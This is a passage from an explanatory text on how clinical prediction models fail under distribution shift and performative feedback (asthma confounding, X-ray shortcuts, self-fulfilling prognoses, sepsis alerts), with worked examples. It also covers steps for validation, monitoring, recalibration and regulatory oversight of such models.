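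Suppose that 20% of asthma patients would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, and that 10% of other patients die. If every asthma patient goes to intensive care, the records show a death rate of 5% with asthma and 10% without. A hospital should use these figures to forecast its number of deaths, but if it used them to decide whom to send home, the death rate among asthma patients would rise from 5% to at least 20%.

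Whether to send an asthma patient home depends on p(death | asthma, do(send home)), but the model learned p(death | asthma) under the existing policy. More records of the same kind would not help, because they contain no asthma patients who went home. Adding treatment as an input would help only if some asthma patients had received ordinary care and the recorded inputs captured any differences in risk between them and the other asthma patients.

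A test at another hospital would not reveal the problem if doctors there also sent asthma patients to intensive care, because p(y|x) would be the same in both places. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of these show the tube that doctors insert as treatment, so a network may learn to detect the tube. It could be accurate on archived X-rays from many hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in new emergency patients, who don't have a tube yet.

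### When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the distribution being predicted, because people act on it. Ordinary training treats the joint distribution of x and y as fixed, but here it depends on the model people use, so deploying a model can itself cause a concept shift.

A useful warning often looks wrong afterwards because people acted on it and prevented the outcome. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without any action, 100 of those 200 would deteriorate, along with 20 of the other 800. If doctors act on the alerts and prevent 60 of the 100 cases, only 40 of the flagged patients deteriorate.

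| | Without action | With action |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 100 of 200 (50%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Deteriorating patients whom the model flagged | 100 of 120 (83%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 780 of 800 (97.5%) | 780 of 800 (97.5%) |

The model ranks patients as well as before, but it seems to have got worse by the first two measures. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that this bias grows as a model gets better at preventing harm. They warn that hospitals may respond by changing or abandoning a model that works.

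Retraining on the new outcomes can make matters worse. Suppose one group of patients has a 40% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it. Doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. The first model correctly predicts 40%, so doctors treat the group and the observed rate falls to 10%. A model retrained on these outcomes predicts 10%, so doctors stop treating the group and the rate goes back to 40%. No forecast for this group can be right once doctors act on it, because any forecast above 20% leads to a rate of 10% and any other leads to a rate of 40%. Predicting the risk without treatment avoids the cycle, since that risk is 40% whatever the doctors do.

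A forecast can also make itself come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical rule that offers a blood-oxygenating machine only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. Some transplant patients fall below this threshold, don't get the machine and die more often as a result, which seems to confirm the forecast. If the machine later improved enough to save many such patients, the hospital's records would not show the improvement, because none of these patients would have received the machine. The model's AUC might rise as more of the patients with the worst forecasts died. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" for accurate models whose use does harm in this way.

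Alerts can also change how the hospital records the outcome. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used requires a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the model looks more accurate. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the four health systems switched versions, which is somewhat reassuring. But the total could also stay stable if the alerts prevented some cases and caused others to be recorded.

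### Steps before deployment

The first step is to draw a causal graph that includes the process that produces the records and labels, the plausible unobserved causes of y, and the decisions that the model will inform. A graph of the sepsis model would show that antibiotic orders follow from a doctor's suspicion, and a graph of the pneumonia records would show that asthma affects treatment. Blaas and colleagues note that many published models for electrocardiograms and chest X-rays leave out recorded variables such as age and sex without explaining why. Developers who draw the graph have to choose deliberately whether to include these variables. However, they can't include anything they haven't thought of, such as the inverted colours at Mount Sinai.

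The next step is to identify which parts of the graph could differ where the model will be used. The model can leave out an unobserved cause if that cause's distribution given the inputs is likely to stay the same. For sepsis, things that could change include the share of cases that begin outside hospital, how quickly the laboratory returns blood counts, and doctors' habits in ordering tests.

Departments can differ as much as hospitals. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) reports that in one hospital, 95.1% of clinical variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Some of this gap may be due to different numbers of patients, since significance depends on sample size. Listing possible shifts helps developers decide what to test,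 but it doesn't show how large the shifts will be.

Developers should then test the model on environments that supplied none of its training data, such as other hospitals, departments or years. A random split of pooled records puts every hospital in both the training and test sets, so a model can score higher by recognising the hospital. Developers should also report results for each environment separately, because the X-ray network's pooled AUC was higher than its AUC at either hospital.

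A model's performance can fall over time even within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a model that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on data collected up to February 2021 but 0.67 on a second dataset running to January 2022. They also re-split the first dataset in 200 different ways, which is a useful check because a lucky split can inflate the first AUC and make the later drop look like distribution shift.

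Testing a model in a few held-out environments gives only a rough idea of how well it will perform in the next one. If the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues were a random sample, a 95% prediction interval for the AUC at a fifth would run from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. Such tests also can't detect a problem that all the environments share, like the treatment of asthma patients.

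Heatmaps that highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction are not a good substitute for these tests. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures, some of which had a watermark. When the watermark was on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in training, the network's AUC dropped from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common on both, which showed that it relied on the watermark. Five popular heatmap methods highlighted the watermark about as strongly in networks for which it had been uninformative in training, or which had never seen one, as in this one.

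Developers can also use the held-out environments to decide which proxies to keep, by comparing models with and without each one. A proxy for a missing cause often improves predictions, so developers should keep it unless it does harm in these tests or its link to that cause is likely to break. The tests can't reveal a break that has not yet happened in any of the environments. Developers should leave out inputs that are effects of the decision the model is meant to inform, even if they improve its AUC. For example, a sepsis model meant to warn doctors early should not depend on their antibiotic orders.

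Finally, a hospital can run the model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did. This measures the model's accuracy on local patients before anyone's response to the scores affects the outcomes. A silent run can't show whether alerts will help patients or how they will change clinicians' behaviour.

### Monitoring and updating

Inputs alone can't show whether a model's estimate of p(y|x) is still correct, so someone has to collect outcomes after deployment. A modest number of outcomes can reveal a large error. If a hospital expects 26% of alerts to be correct, as in Oregon, but only 13% are, as in Michigan, checking 100 alerts will usually reveal the difference. The sample should also include some unflagged patients, because checking only flagged ones can't reveal the cases the model misses.

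These outcomes also reflect what clinicians did in response to the alerts. Ansari and colleagues discuss several ways to deal with this:

- **Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients** gives an unbiased measure of accuracy, but it becomes hard to justify once the alerts are part of normal care.
- **Tracking patients' outcomes instead of the model's accuracy** shows whether care is improving, but not why. Outcomes may stay the same because doctors ignore good alerts or have no effective treatment.
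- **Adding treatment to the model's inputs** works only if the other inputs account for every difference between treated and untreated patients that affects the outcome.
- **Estimating what would have happened without the model** requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect.

Their own method takes the last approach. In the example above, the alerts reduced the overall rate of deterioration by 6 percentage points, and the model flagged 20% of patients. The share of alerts that would have been correct without any action is therefore

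0.20 + 0.06/0.20 = 0.50

This recovers the original 50%. In practice the hospital can't observe the 6 points directly. It has to estimate them from the treatment's effect and the change in how many patients receive it, and an unrecorded confounder could bias the estimate. The method also assumes a single prediction for each patient, so it does not yet cover models that update their scores every 15 minutes, as Epic's does.

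Monitoring should cover calibration (whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies) as well as AUC. In the clinic's flu epidemic, the true probability of flu given a fever rose from 0.6 to 0.9. The AUC would not have changed, because fever was as common as before among patients with flu and among those without it. *SMART* (2026), which proposes a format for documenting clinical models, gives a sample plan that would probably catch such a change. The plan includes a review of calibration and AUC every three months, and a new validation if the outcome's frequency shifts by more than 10% or the AUC falls below 0.72.

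If the model has become inaccurate, the simplest repair is to recalibrate it by multiplying all its predicted odds by the same number. This corrects the predictions exactly in the epidemic example. The odds of flu among all patients rose from 0.25 to 1.5, a factor of 6, and multiplying the old predicted odds by 6 changes the predicted probabilities from 0.6 and 0.07 to the correct 0.9 and 0.3.

In the ice-cream example, where the hidden weather changed, recalibration is only approximate. Multiplying the odds by the factor that gives the right total number of sales turns the southern model's predictions into 0.37 with shorts and 0.10 without. The true northern values are 0.34 and 0.11. If a relationship has reversed, as the one between colour and label does in Colored MNIST, multiplying the odds can't fix it and the model needs retraining.

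Retraining can fix more, but it needs more labels, and the model may learn the effects of its own alerts. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) proposes testing a model on each new case as it arrives, before using that case in an update. These tests can show that the model has drifted, but not whether the cause is a new kind of patient or the doctors' response to its predictions.

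### What regulators ask for

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes future changes to a model, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Under the guidance, which *SMART* quotes, the manufacturer should also document each modification. This makes planned retraining easier, but it helps only if someone notices that the model needs to change.

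Such monitoring appears to be uncommon. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) cites a study in which only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for monitoring after deployment. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. It also cites an analysis showing that the FDA had authorised most of the AI devices examined based on retrospective studies at a single site. Such studies can't detect differences between hospitals or the effects of doctors acting on a model's predictions.
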